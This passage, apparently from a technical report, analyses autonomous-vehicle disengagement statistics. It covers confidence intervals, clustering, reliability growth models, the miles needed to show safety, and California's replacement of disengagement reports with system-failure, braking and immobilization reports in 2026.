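The last two rows differ because PlusAI's 2026 release mentions only remote operators, not safety drivers. The company may have shortened the definition without changing the calculation. Aurora's figures depend on its own simulation. If Aurora had judged the one-mile takeover necessary, its share of loads at 100% would have fallen from 90% to 80%.

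Without a safety driver, developers can no longer use takeovers from the driver's seat as a measure. Aurora's *Third Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2025) instead highlights more than 100,000 driverless miles, deliveries that were always on time, and no collisions attributed to its system. Punctuality matters to customers but is not evidence of safety, and the collision figure depends on who decides which crashes to attribute to the system.

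## What disengagement rates can and cannot show

For years, the usual public measure was the disengagement rate, which is the number of disengagements divided by exposure, normally automated miles. Developers now increasingly publish their own measures as well. Dividing by miles matters because test programs change size quickly. The California DMV reported that automated miles on the state's public roads rose from about 500,000 to 2.05 million in one annual reporting cycle. If disengagements had doubled over the same period, the rate would still have fallen by about half.

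### A rate and its margin of error

Waymo had 21 disengagements in 628,839 miles of California testing in 2020, or one every 29,945 miles, according to The Robot Report. Government Technology gives the same count and reports that most involved either an unwanted maneuver or an object the vehicle had not detected correctly.

Twenty-one is a small number. The same vehicles running the same software for another year could easily have produced 15 or 28. If events occur independently and at a constant rate, their count follows a Poisson distribution, and a 95% interval comes from asking which expected counts fit with seeing 21:

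- With an expected count of 13.0, there would be only a 2.5% chance of seeing 21 or more.
- With an expected count of 32.1, there would be only a 2.5% chance of seeing 21 or fewer.

Dividing the miles by each of these gives a range from one disengagement every 19,600 miles to one every 48,400. For any count *x*, the two limits are

lower = ½ χ²(0.025; 2*x*)  and  upper = ½ χ²(0.975; 2*x* + 2)

where χ² is the chi-squared quantile that most spreadsheets can calculate. A common shortcut, *x* ± 1.96√*x*, gives 12.0 to 30.0 here, which is a little too low at both ends. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a study for the research organization RAND, use the shortcut only when they expect more than 30 events.

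If a vehicle records no disengagements in *n* miles, the upper 95% limit on its disengagement rate is about 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three. At a true rate *r*, the chance of no events in *n* miles is e^(−*rn*), which falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3. A truck that has driven 6,000 miles without a disengagement could therefore still average one every 2,000 miles.

### Clustering

These formulas assume that one disengagement doesn't make another more likely, but a single fault can cause many. On one night in Iowa, a full disk led to 20 takeovers. Counting them as 20 independent events makes the interval too narrow.

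Analysts measure this with a dispersion factor, which is the ratio of the counts' actual variance to the variance a Poisson distribution would produce. A factor of 1 means there is no extra variation. The margin of error grows with the square root of the factor, so a factor of 4 doubles it. In the last phase of the Iowa project, takeovers averaged 13.0 per drive with a standard deviation of 3.8, so the factor is about 3.8² / 13.0, or 1.1, and the simple interval would work well.

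It works less well for some companies in California. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, fitted a monthly trend to four companies' disengagements from December 2017 to November 2019. The intervals below follow from their standard errors, which allow for the extra variation.

| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Dispersion factor | Change in rate per month (95% interval) |
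|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | 2.03 | −2.1% (−5.1% to +1.0%) |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | 1.09 | −7.0% (−9.1% to −4.7%) |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | 2.99 | −13.6% (−20.4% to −6.2%) |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | 1.12 | +0.8% (−3.6% to +5.5%) |

Waymo's apparent slow improvement can't be distinguished from no change once the analysis allows for clustering of disengagements. Pan and colleagues recommend that a developer in this position keep monitoring and not report progress. If Waymo's disengagements were equally clustered in 2020, the interval for that year widens to roughly one disengagement every 16,000 to 55,000 miles.

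The factor doesn't explain the extra variation. A bad software release could cause it, but so could a month of testing on harder roads.

### Software that keeps changing

A yearly rate also averages over many versions of the software. Reliability growth models, which engineers developed for ordinary software, let the rate change as people find and fix faults. Hong, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data*, applied several to the same four companies. For each vehicle, the expected number of disengagements on day *t* is a baseline rate for that day multiplied by the miles the vehicle drove. In one of their models, known as Musa-Okumoto, the baseline rate is

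λ(*t*) = θ₂ / (1 + θ₁θ₂*t*)

θ₂ is the starting rate and θ₁ controls how fast it falls. Suppose the starting rate is 0.2 disengagements per 1,000 miles and θ₁θ₂ is 0.01 per day. The rate halves to 0.1 by day 100 and reaches 0.05, or one disengagement every 20,000 miles, by day 300. Each halving takes longer than the last, which makes sense if engineers fix the most frequent faults first. Hong and colleagues also fitted a flexible curve, to check whether the formula suits the data, and a term for differences between vehicles.

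In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and Flynn (2019) fitted growth models to 51 months of Waymo's data and used the models' past errors to correct their forecasts. They consider the results valuable for planning tests.

The forecasts are less suited to deciding whether a vehicle is safe. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, point out that a falling trend does not mean every update is an improvement. The most important forecast is for the newest version, but the model has no data on that version yet. If an update on day 300 of the example pushes the true rate back up to 0.2, the model still predicts one disengagement in the next 20,000 miles, while the vehicles will average four. Engineers would probably notice that increase within weeks, but they would not notice a similar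 increase in a type of crash that happens once in a million miles.

### Why a low rate need not mean a safe system

Even a precise, up-to-date rate mixes the behavior of the vehicle with that of the safety driver:

observed rate = (hazards × share caught) + precautionary takeovers

A hazard here is a situation in which the ADS would cause harm if nobody intervened. The two systems below are hypothetical, and the figures are per 10,000 miles.

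| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards | 2 | 4 |
| Share the safety driver catches | 95% | 70% |
| Precautionary takeovers | 8 | 1 |
| **Observed disengagements** | **9.9** | **3.8** |
| Hazards nobody catches | 0.1 | 1.2 |

B creates twice as many hazards as A, and the safety driver misses 12 times as many, even though A's disengagement rate is 2.6 times as high as B's. B would also be the worse choice for driving without a safety driver, because all four of its hazards would go uncaught, compared with two for A.

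Replay simulation can remove the precautionary takeovers from the count. That leaves 1.9 for A and 2.8 for B, which ranks them correctly but makes B look only about 1.5 times as bad as A. Finding the rest of the difference requires searching for hazards nobody caught, for example by reviewing video.

A developer could also lower its disengagement rate without changing the software. Suppose the company testing system A tells its safety drivers to wait longer before stepping in. Precautionary takeovers fall from 8 to 1, and the share of hazards caught drops to 70%. The observed rate falls from 9.9 to 2.4, while uncaught hazards rise from 0.1 to 0.6. Zhao, Salako and colleagues warn about this incentive to lower the rate without improving safety.

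Human decisions account for most of the California data. In *Trends in Autonomous Vehicle Performance*, safety drivers initiated 77% of about 39,000 disengagements.

Some statisticians nevertheless use the disengagement rate as a proxy for reliability. Hong and colleagues do so, as does *Planning Reliability Assurance Tests for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), which uses disengagement data to plan how much testing a vehicle needs. This is reasonable if the share of hazards caught and the number of precautionary takeovers stay about the same, because the observed rate then tracks the hazards. But both tend to change as a system improves and its safety drivers grow complacent, so the rate can fall faster than the hazards do.

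### Why the rates cannot rank companies

The Robot Report listed Waymo at 29,945 miles driven per disengagement in 2020, Zoox at 1,627 and Aurora at 330. These figures alone are not a reliable way to rank the companies.

*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) argues that this misuses data collected for another purpose. California's reports described each permit holder's testing, and the DMV did not present them as a comparison between companies. The paper gives several reasons why such data may not support a claim about which system is safer. The recorded event may not measure the ability in question, as with systems A and B. The exposure may differ or be missing. The vehicles may have driven in different conditions, and the companies may have captured events in different ways.

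Differences in roads alone can reverse a ranking of companies by disengagement rate. For example, company C could have a better system than company D both downtown and on highways, but do 90% of its testing downtown while D does 90% on highways. If disengagements are much more frequent downtown, C could still have the higher overall rate.

| Disengagements per 10,000 miles | Company C | Company D |
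|---|---|---|
| On highways | 0.5 | 1 |
| Downtown | 8 | 12 |
| **Overall** | **7.25** | **2.1** |

D's overall rate is less than a third of C's. An analyst could correct for the difference in roads by recalculating both rates for the same mix. With half the miles on each kind of road, C's rate would be 4.25 and D's 6.5. This requires mileage for each kind of road, but the California DMV's *Annual Report of Autonomous Vehicle Disengagement* (2020), the form companies filled in, broke mileage down only by vehicle and month. *Trends in Autonomous Vehicle Performance* can therefore show that 82% of disengagements happened on streets and 18% on highways, but not which kind of road had more per mile.

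Traffic, weather, time of day and the purpose of the test have similar effects. A team trying out new software at difficult intersections hopes to find failures, unlike a team rehearsing a commercial route. The law firm Fenwick argues in *Autonomous Vehicle Reporting Data Is Driving AV Innovation Right Off the Road* that the metric rewards companies for testing in easier conditions. A company that avoids downtown will have a better disengagement rate but will probably learn less from its tests.

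Pooling the companies' data doesn't reliably show whether vehicles are improving either. According to the yearly totals in *Trends in Autonomous Vehicle Performance*, disengagements per mile across the industry fell by about three-quarters between 2019 and 2022. But three companies (Toyota's research institute, Apple and Mercedes-Benz) reported 61% of the disengagements in the study. If one company with a very high rate stops testing, the industry's rate drops even if no vehicle has improved.

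Lin and colleagues propose that anyone making a comparison first write an "evaluation contract" that states the ability they want to compare, the exposure, the driving conditions, how events enter the data, the comparison group, and who has access to the evidence. Their position paper doesn't test the idea. Under such a contract, two robotaxi developers would probably have to drive the same streets at the same hours, give their safety drivers the same instructions, and use the same definition of a disengagement. Companies that share neither routes nor logs are unlikely to arrange that on their own.

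### When one developer's trend is informative

Comparing a developer's disengagement rate with its own earlier rates avoids some of these problems, as long as the roads, the crew's instructions and the definition of a disengagement have stayed roughly the same. The comparison also needs enough events to tell a trend from chance.

Waymo's results in California show how far this can go:

| Year | Miles per disengagement | Change from the year before |
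|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 11,017 | |
| 2019 | 13,219 | 1.2 times as far |
| 2020 | 29,945 | 2.3 times as far |

Waymo (2019) reported the 2018 figure as a sign of progress. The improvement in 2019 could easily be chance. Waymo had 110 disengagements in 2019, according to The Robot Report's *Self-driving vehicles drove nearly 2.9M test miles in California*, and the two-year total of 224 leaves 114 for 2018. With counts of that size, the 95% interval for the average distance between disengagements in 2019 runs from 0.9 to 1.6 times the 2018 distance, even before any allowance for clustering.

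The jump in 2020 is less likely to be luck. Assuming the same clustering as in the previous two years, the interval for the change in distance between disengagements runs from 1.2 to 4.4 times as far, so something else probably changed. Better software could explain the jump, but so could easier driving. The pandemic shut down many test programs for part of that year, and Waymo drove less than half as many miles as in 2019. The roads may have been emptier, and the miles Waymo dropped may have been harder than the ones it kept. But Waymo had also added new test locations, which could have made the driving more difficult. The disengagement rate alone can't show how much each of these factors mattered.

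A narrower count on a fixed route is more convincing. Takeovers at railroad crossings in Iowa fell from 21 in the ten drives of Phase 5 to one in the 20 drives of Phase 6. Chance is not a plausible explanation for a drop this large, and neither is an easier route, because the bus followed the same loop. A developer that wants a meaningful trend can repeat a reference route with each major release and count takeovers there by cause.

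### Whether disengagements predict crashes

There is little evidence that disengagement rates predict crash rates, and the correlation could be positive or negative. Poor software causes both disengagements and crashes, which would make the two rise together. But a cautious safety driver disengages more often and has fewer crashes. One system could have fewer disengagements than another and still have more crashes, both during testing and afterward.

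Published trends don't show a clear link between disengagement rates and crash rates. Zhao, Salako and colleagues cite work by Banerjee and colleagues (2018), in which disengagements per mile fell as companies drove more miles over three years. They also cite a statistical study in which the accident rate of autonomous vehicles appeared constant over time. Together, these findings suggest that disengagement rates can fall without a fall in crash rates, but the evidence is weak. There may have been too few crashes to reveal a change in the crash rate.

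Kalra and Paddock report that Google's vehicles had 11 crashes in about 1.3 million automated miles from 2009 to 2015. Seven of the 11 were too minor to require a report to the DMV. The Poisson interval for the crash rate runs from one crash every 66,000 miles to one every 237,000. Because the rate is uncertain by more than a factor of three even after six years of driving, year-to-year changes in it can't be used to test whether disengagements are a good predictor of crashes.

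In Waymo's replays, almost none of its disengagements became crashes, which is another reason to expect a weak link between disengagement rates and crash rates. The number of disengagements that end in contact when replayed should predict crashes better than the total does, but it depends on the developer's simulator.

Pan and colleagues advise against adding collisions and disengagements together without a model of how severe each is. A combined total would mostly reflect disengagements, which are far more common.

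### How many miles it would take

Counting crashes directly avoids the question of whether disengagements predict them, but it requires enormous driving distances. Kalra and Paddock calculated how far autonomous vehicles would have to drive to show that they match or beat American drivers, who had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. If the vehicles had no deaths, the rule of three applies again, and the distance needed for 95% confidence is 3 / 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles.

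| To show with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| a rate no worse than human drivers', after a perfect record | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| the true rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| a rate lower than human drivers', if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row also requires an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if the vehicles really are 20% safer. Without that requirement, 5 billion miles would be enough for a test based on deaths, but the test would miss the improvement half the time. For vehicles that are only 5% safer, the distance rises to 215 billion miles.

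A fleet of 100 vehicles averaging 25 miles per hour around the clock would need 12.5 years to drive the 275 million miles and about 500 years to drive the 11 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that, before releasing a vehicle, developers cannot prove by test driving alone that it causes fewer deaths or injuries.

The argument is strongest for deaths and for small test fleets. A few million miles can provide some evidence about crashes and injuries if the record is nearly perfect. Kalra (2016), in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, notes that 10,000 vehicles could cover the 275 million miles in six weeks. That would be strong evidence, but 10,000 unproven vehicles would already be on public roads.

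The distances are also optimistic in some ways. They apply only if the software stays the same throughout, but developers update it often. They are based on a known, fixed human death rate, although that rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. In a test with safety drivers, a clean record results from both the vehicle and the driver.

### Adding what is known before the test

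Kalra and Paddock's calculation uses no existing knowledge of the vehicle, but developers usually have some from simulation, closed-course tests and design checks. An assessor can include this knowledge with Bayesian statistics by stating a belief about the failure rate before the test, called a prior, and updating it with the results.

A prior normally has to give a probability for every possible failure rate, and nobody knows enough to do that. With few or no failures in the data, the conclusion can depend heavily on details that the assessor made up. Zhao, Salako and colleagues use conservative Bayesian inference to avoid this problem. The assessor makes only a limited statement, such as "I am 90% confident that the vehicle meets its design goal." Many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that leads to the least favorable conclusion.

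Suppose the goal is a death rate ε, the rate to be shown is *p*, and the assessor's confidence that the vehicle meets the goal is θ. After a test with no deaths, the least favorable prior puts all of the remaining doubt at a rate just above *p*, where a clean record has the hardest time ruling it out. For very small rates, the distance needed to reach confidence *c* is then approximately

*n* = ln[ *c*(1 − θ) / ((1 − *c*)θ) ] / (*p* − ε)

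In their example, *p* is the human death rate, the goal is a rate 100 times lower, and *c* is 95%. They give the results for 10% and 90%, and the other two results follow from the formula.

| Confidence before the test that the vehicle meets the goal | Miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | none |

An assessor who is 50% confident before the test needs almost the same distance as in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. One who is already 95% confident needs no test, because the test was meant to provide that level of confidence. The method is therefore only as good as the reasons for the prior confidence in the first column. Zhao, Salako and colleagues suggest that a simple backup system could provide such reasons if it can bring the vehicle to a safe stop and engineers can verify it by established methods. They acknowledge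 that finding support for such strong beliefs still needs research. A skeptic could fairly say that justifying the prior has replaced road testing as the hard part of the problem.

The method requires many more miles of driving once deaths have occurred. After 43 deaths, it requires about 79 billion miles to show a death rate 20% below that of human drivers, compared with 5 billion under Kalra and Paddock's approach.

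It can also account for software updates. Suppose a developer replaces a version that has driven 69 million miles without a death. An assessor who is certain that the new version is no worse can reuse all the old miles. If the assessor is 99% sure, the new version needs another 19 million miles, and at 80% it needs about 170 million. Small doubts about an update can therefore add millions of miles of driving, which is a good argument for thorough regression testing.

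*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows that when a log lacks detail, an assessor who tries to use it conservatively can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. The paper considers a monitor that decides whether to let the driving software proceed or to intervene. The monitor can fail by intervening for no reason or by missing a real danger. In the paper's illustration, it makes 50,000 decisions and fails twice in each way, but a coarse log would record only "four failures". A list of disengagements that doesn't separate needed takeovers from precautionary ones lacks similar detail.

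### Leading and lagging measures

Safety engineers distinguish between lagging measures, such as crashes and injuries, which count harm after it has happened, and leading measures, such as hard braking and late detection of pedestrians, which should change before anyone gets hurt. Leading events happen often enough to count, but they are useful only if they are connected to harm.

Disengagements are a leading measure with a human in the middle. Developers can reduce their reliance on them by starting from specific hazards. Correa Jullian, D'Agostino and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Vehicle Safety*, take this approach for heavy trucks, deriving safety measures from an analysis of what can go wrong between the truck and its safety driver or remote operator. For a truck fleet, the result might include measures like these:

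| Hazard | Leading measure | Lagging measure |
|---|---|---|
| The truck drifts out of its lane | time spent close to a lane line | sideswipes and run-off-road crashes |
| The safety driver stops watching | share of miles with eyes off the road | crashes after a late takeover |
| A remote operator responds slowly | delay before the operator answers | crashes involving a truck stopped in traffic |

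None of these leading measures depends on someone deciding to take over, so they also provide a check on the disengagement rate. If disengagements fall by half and the trucks spend less time near the lane lines, the software has probably improved. But if the trucks wander as much as before and the safety drivers look away more often, the drop probably comes from a change in the crew.

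## California's disengagement reports and their replacement

Most public figures on disengagements come from California. Starting in 2014, the state required every company testing autonomous vehicles on its roads to report disengagements to the DMV, which published the reports each year. In April 2026 the state replaced these reports with separate ones on system failures, hard braking, stranded vehicles and mileage.

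### The old rule

The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* contains the old rule, section 227.50. It did not cover every change from automated to manual mode. A company had to report a disengagement only in these situations:

- The autonomous mode switched off after the detection of a failure in the technology.
- Safe operation required the safety driver to switch it off and take immediate manual control.
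- In a vehicle without a driver, the safety of the vehicle, its occupants or the public required switching it off.

For each disengagement, the company reported the type of road, whether a driver was aboard, and whether the vehicle could operate without one. It also reported whether the technology, the safety driver, a remote operator or a passenger initiated the disengagement, and described the cause in language a non-technical person could understand. Separately, it listed the automated miles each vehicle drove each month.

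The reporting year ran from December 1 to November 30, and reports were due on January 1. The DMV released the 2025 reports on February 20, 2026, so the public did not learn of a disengagement on December 1, 2024 until more than 14 months later. New permit holders had longer to report, so a company that received its first permit in early 2023 did not have to file until January 2025.

### Mileage and results

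The DMV gives the totals for 2023 and 2024 in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders Report a Record 9 Million Test Miles* (2024) and *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025). *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million* (2026) gives only a rounded total for 2025. The driverless figure for 2025 comes from the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for legislators.

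| Reporting year | Miles with a safety driver | Driverless test miles | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5,801,069 | 3,267,792 | 9,068,861 |
| 2024 | 3,945,171 | 552,895 | 4,498,066 |
| 2025 | at least 4.8 million | 4.192 million | more than 9 million |

Driverless test miles fell by 83% in 2024. Much of the drop probably came from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, which lost its driverless permits in October 2023.

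The reports also left out a growing amount of driving, because companies did not have to report disengagements under a deployment permit, which allows commercial service. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, according to the California State Assembly. All companies together reported roughly 23 million test miles for the three years in the table, so the reports left out most of Waymo's driving.

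The advocacy group Consumer Watchdog compared three companies' 2025 results in *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*:

| Company | Miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

The three companies' miles add up to 4.7 million, close to the state's total for tests with a safety driver, so the figures probably leave out driverless tests.

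Waymo averaged 29,945 miles per disengagement in 2020, more than 50% farther than in 2025. It had only 21 disengagements in 2020, so chance could just barely explain the difference. Still, the figures don't show the improvement one would expect from a company that was providing more than a million passenger trips a month in the state by September 2025. A likely reason is that Waymo's routine driving had moved to its deployment permit, leaving newer and harder driving, such as on freeways, in the test figures.

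### Deciding what to report

The old definition depended on whether safe operation "required" a takeover, and the company made that decision. The last 20 Iowa drives show how much this could matter, although California's rule didn't apply to them. The safety drivers took over 259 times in 950 automated miles:

| What the company reports | Count | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|
| Only wrong responses at traffic lights | 7 | 136 |
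| Those, plus turns with traffic approaching | 59 | 16 |
| Every voluntary takeover | 259 | 3.7 |

The first choice is too narrow because it ignores the drift onto the rumble strips, and the last is too broad because it includes takeovers for convenience. Companies could still reasonably differ on what to report between these two. For example, one could report all 13 takeovers for turns on which the bus stopped in the middle of an intersection, and another could report none of them.

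Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019) calls disengagements "a messy statistic" because teams reported different things. An earlier Robohub article, *California publishes robocar intervention reports*, notes that safety drivers were typically told to disengage if they had any doubts, and that companies and drivers differed on what counted as a doubt.

Apple's results show how hard the figures were to interpret. Its average distance between disengagements rose from about one mile to 118 miles in a single year, according to Claims Journal (2020), while the company sharply cut its testing. Better software, easier roads and a different way of counting could each have contributed to the increase, but readers cannot tell from the published rate which of them did.

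### Critics and defenders

Developers disliked the reports. Cruise published a post in 2020 titled "The Disengagement Myth", and both Cruise and Waymo rejected the measure around the time that year's results came out, as Andrew Hawkins reported in *Everyone hates California's self-driving car reports*. Their objection has merit because a disengagement rate can't rank companies or show that a vehicle is ready to drive alone. The DMV also warned in its annual releases that the reports were not for comparing companies.

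The best argument for publishing the reports was that outsiders had little other information about the technology. Claims Journal described the figures as the US public's only standardized measure of it. A 2019 Verge article, reposted by techyes, called the reports the public's "best glimpse" into road testing but warned that companies had a lot of leeway in what they reported.

Consumer Watchdog used Nuro's figures, which show a fall from an average of 2,044 miles per disengagement in 2024 to 646 in 2025. If the disengagements were independent events, the 95% interval for the increase in their rate is 2.5 to 4.0 times, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The public had good reason to ask what had changed, because Nuro was about to supply the driving software for Uber's robotaxis in San Francisco. The increase could be due to a harder route, a new vehicle or worse software.

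But the group claimed in its headline that Nuro "could not go" 700 miles without human intervention, which misreads an average as a limit. At a constant rate of one disengagement per 646 miles, a vehicle has about a one-in-three chance of driving 700 miles without any (e^(−700/646) = 0.34). The group also compared Nuro directly with Waymo and Zoox, which the DMV had warned against. At the time, it was campaigning against an Uber ballot measure that it said would limit the company's liability.

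Some legislators wanted to extend disengagement reporting. The California Legislature's *CA AB3061*, a bill from the 2023–2024 session, noted that the DMV stopped collecting data once a company moved from testing to deployment. One version would have required companies to report every collision, traffic violation and disengagement starting July 31, 2025. A later version set deadlines for collision reports, ranging from one day if someone died or went to the hospital to 45 days for some less serious cases, and added quarterly summaries. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, after the DMV had published its own draft rules.

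### The 2026 rules

The DMV adopted the new rules on April 28, 2026, a year after the formal comment process began. In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the DMV says stakeholders had asked it to replace disengagement reports with reports of system failures, partly to avoid the burden of reporting routine takeovers. The DMV concluded that the old reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights".

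What a company files now depends on its permit. *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026), a DMV memo to the industry, sets this schedule:

| Report | Testing with a safety driver | Driverless testing | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| System failures | monthly | none | quarterly, Level 3 only |
| Immobilizations | none | monthly | quarterly |
| Braking events | monthly | monthly | none |
| Miles traveled | monthly | monthly | quarterly |

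Companies with any of these permits must also send the DMV the crash reports they file with the federal government.

**System failures.** The system-failure report is the closest successor to the disengagement report. Section 227.56 of the *Order to Adopt* requires a company to report each time a safety driver takes over the driving, or performs the fallback, in response to a system failure, regardless of what the company's simulations predict. The old rule did not address simulation, so a company might have argued that a takeover was not required for safety if a simulated replay without it showed no harm.

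Each entry has a date, a time, a cause, and coordinates to four decimal places, which narrow the location to about 11 meters north to south. The *Dynamic Driving Task Performance Relevant System Failure Reporting Template*, the form that companies fill in, lists longitudes without a minus sign, so plotting the raw numbers would put San Francisco locations in the Yellow Sea.

The form offers nine causes and lets companies choose more than one:

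1. Software
2. Hardware
3. Other road users
4. Weather
5. Road surface or traffic
6. Construction
7. Loss of communication
8. Other emergencies
9. Collisions

The rule still calls for a description in plain language, but the form has a single column for the cause, with instructions to enter the numbers that apply. If companies enter only the numbers, the public will know less than before, because "software" could mean either a failure to detect a child or a full disk.

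The DMV can ask for more at any time, including camera footage, sensor data and the software's steering and braking commands from up to 30 seconds before the event. A developer that records only around disengagements therefore needs a buffer at least that long. For crashes, the rules require a separate read-only recording of the last 30 seconds, which the company must keep for three years. Section 227.56 sets no retention period for data on system failures, so a developer could delete the data before the DMV asks for it.

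**Mileage.** Companies report automated miles for each vehicle, separately for driverless tests and tests with a safety driver, but they don't break the miles down by type of road. Readers can use the coordinates to identify failures on freeways, but they can't tell how many freeway miles the vehicles drove, so comparing companies that test on different roads is still a problem.

An **immobilization** occurs when a driverless vehicle stops in an active lane and can't continue, so someone has to retrieve it or drive it, on the scene or remotely. The report includes how long the vehicle was stopped and whether it blocked emergency responders or stood on rail tracks. The DMV previously learned of such events only from news reports and social media, according to the California State Assembly.

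The definition may exclude many stops that block traffic. During a San Francisco power cut in December 2025, Waymo's vehicles stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. A vehicle that waits ten minutes at a dark traffic signal and then drives on by itself has blocked a lane, but nobody had to retrieve or drive it. The rules are less clear when a vehicle drives away after a remote assistant gives it advice. The definition seems to exclude that case, but the report has an option for vehicles that moved on a remote assistant's command.

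### The braking threshold

Hard braking matters because other vehicles may hit a vehicle that stops suddenly. The California State Assembly cites a study in which rear-end collisions made up 58% of the autonomous vehicle crashes reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022.

The final rule kept the proposed threshold. On roads with a speed limit of at least 35 mph, companies must report braking by the ADS that reduces speed by at least 3 meters per second (about 7 mph), with a deceleration above 5 meters per second squared for at least half a second.

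The numbers don't quite fit together. Braking at 5 meters per second squared for half a second reduces speed by only 2.5 meters per second, so a vehicle that barely meets the first two limits fails the third. It has to brake either harder or longer:

| Braking by the ADS | Speed lost | Report? |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 m/s² for 0.5 s | 2.75 m/s | no |
| 6 m/s² for 0.5 s | 3 m/s | yes |
| 5.5 m/s² for 0.6 s | 3.3 m/s | yes |
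| 4.5 m/s² for 3 s | 13.5 m/s | no |

The last vehicle has slowed by 30 mph without triggering a report. The rule also does not specify whether to count the total speed lost or only the speed lost during hard braking. A vehicle that brakes at 5.5 meters per second squared for half a second and then gently for another second may lose more than 3 meters per second in total, but less than that during the hard braking.

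Even so, this measure is better than a disengagement count in one respect, because software can apply it to every mile without human judgment. The report also includes the object that triggered the braking, with an option for "no recognized object", which should reveal false alarms like those Zoox's test drivers described. The main gap is that the speed limit excludes slower city streets, where robotaxis do much of their driving.

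### Does bad driving count as a system failure?

The state justified the change partly by describing the old rule too broadly. According to the *Final Statement of Reasons*, the rule required companies to report "any deactivation of autonomous mode", including precautionary and routine ones, but section 227.50 covered only detected failures and takeovers required for safety. Some companies may have reported routine takeovers anyway, to be cautious, but the DMV could have fixed that by clarifying the old definition.

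Under the new definition, a system failure is a "malfunction" that prevents the ADS from reliably doing its part of the driving on a sustained basis. It is unclear whether this includes software that works as designed but drives badly.

| Event | Old rule | New system failure report |
|---|---|---|
| A sensor fails and the safety driver takes over | yes | yes |
| A positioning fault causes a drift, and the safety driver steers back | yes | yes |
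| The ADS, with no fault, turns in front of an oncoming car, and the safety driver brakes | yes | unclear |
| The safety driver steers around a parked delivery van | no | no |
| A driverless test vehicle detects a sensor failure, stops on the shoulder and switches off | yes | no |

On a narrow reading, the left turn does not count as a system failure. Nothing malfunctioned, and one poor decision is not a sustained problem. SAE International, whose terms the DMV adopted, also distinguishes system failures from ordinary driving errors.

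There are good arguments for a broader reading. The definition includes situations where the system's performance is "degraded or inhibited", and the list of causes includes other road users, weather and construction, none of which is a malfunction. The DMV also wrote that the data should reflect "actual performance issues", and turning in front of oncoming cars is such an issue.

The narrow reading, under which companies report only malfunctions, seems closer to the text, but it would remove most of the useful reports. Fu and colleagues attributed only 14% of the disengagements in the 2021 reports to malfunctions. A company that reported only those could cut its total by more than four-fifths without changing its vehicles. The excluded reports might include events like the Tempe crash, since Uber's system reported no sensor or system failure on that trip.

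The DMV could settle this with a few worked examples in its guidance. Until it does, a company may report few system failures only because it has chosen the narrow reading.

### What the new reports leave out

The new form has no field for who initiated a disengagement. The old rule required companies to report this, which hinted at whether the automation had given a warning. The Iowa bus sometimes sounded a warning when its data were late, but once the automation failed without any alert, which would be far more dangerous in a vehicle with nobody at the wheel. On the new form, both cases could appear as a software issue with a time and a place.

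The system failure form also lacks a vehicle identification number, although the braking and immobilization reports require one. If a company reports 40 failures in a month, readers can't tell from the form whether they came from one faulty vehicle or from 40.

Reporting on driverless tests has lost the most detail. The old rule covered disengagements in vehicles without a driver, but the new system failure report covers only tests with a driver, so a driverless vehicle that fails and stops safely on the shoulder may not appear in any regular report.

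In return, the DMV gets precise locations, monthly figures, and its own regular data on immobilizations and commercial-service mileage, which it did not collect before. These additions are useful, particularly now that much of the driving happens under deployment permits. But system failure counts can't extend the old disengagement trend line, because they measure something different.

The last annual reports end on November 30, 2025, and the new reporting requirements took effect on August 26, 2026, 120 days after the rules. The state appears to have no regular takeover reports for the nearly nine months in between. The first quarterly reports were due by September 30, and the first monthly ones at about the same time. As of early December 2026, the DMV does not appear to have published any of them.

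How much the public will see is uncertain. Companies must give the DMV a redacted copy of the data they submit, with a justification for each redaction, and the DMV may have to release that copy under the state's public records law. The old rule didn't require publication either, but the DMV published the reports.

### How the records affect permits

A company applying to test without a safety driver must report its automated miles, its collisions over the past year, and its hard braking in similar conditions. It must also count every system failure from the past year and fully describe the contributing factors. This count is broader than the monthly one because it includes failures that didn't lead to a takeover. The DMV can compare the two counts and ask about any failures that appear only in the application.

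Developers of heavy trucks can drive most of their required miles in other states if they supply the same kinds of records for that driving. The *Order to Adopt* sets the total requirement at 250,000 miles with a safety driver, but the DMV's announcement, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), and the assembly paper both give 500,000.

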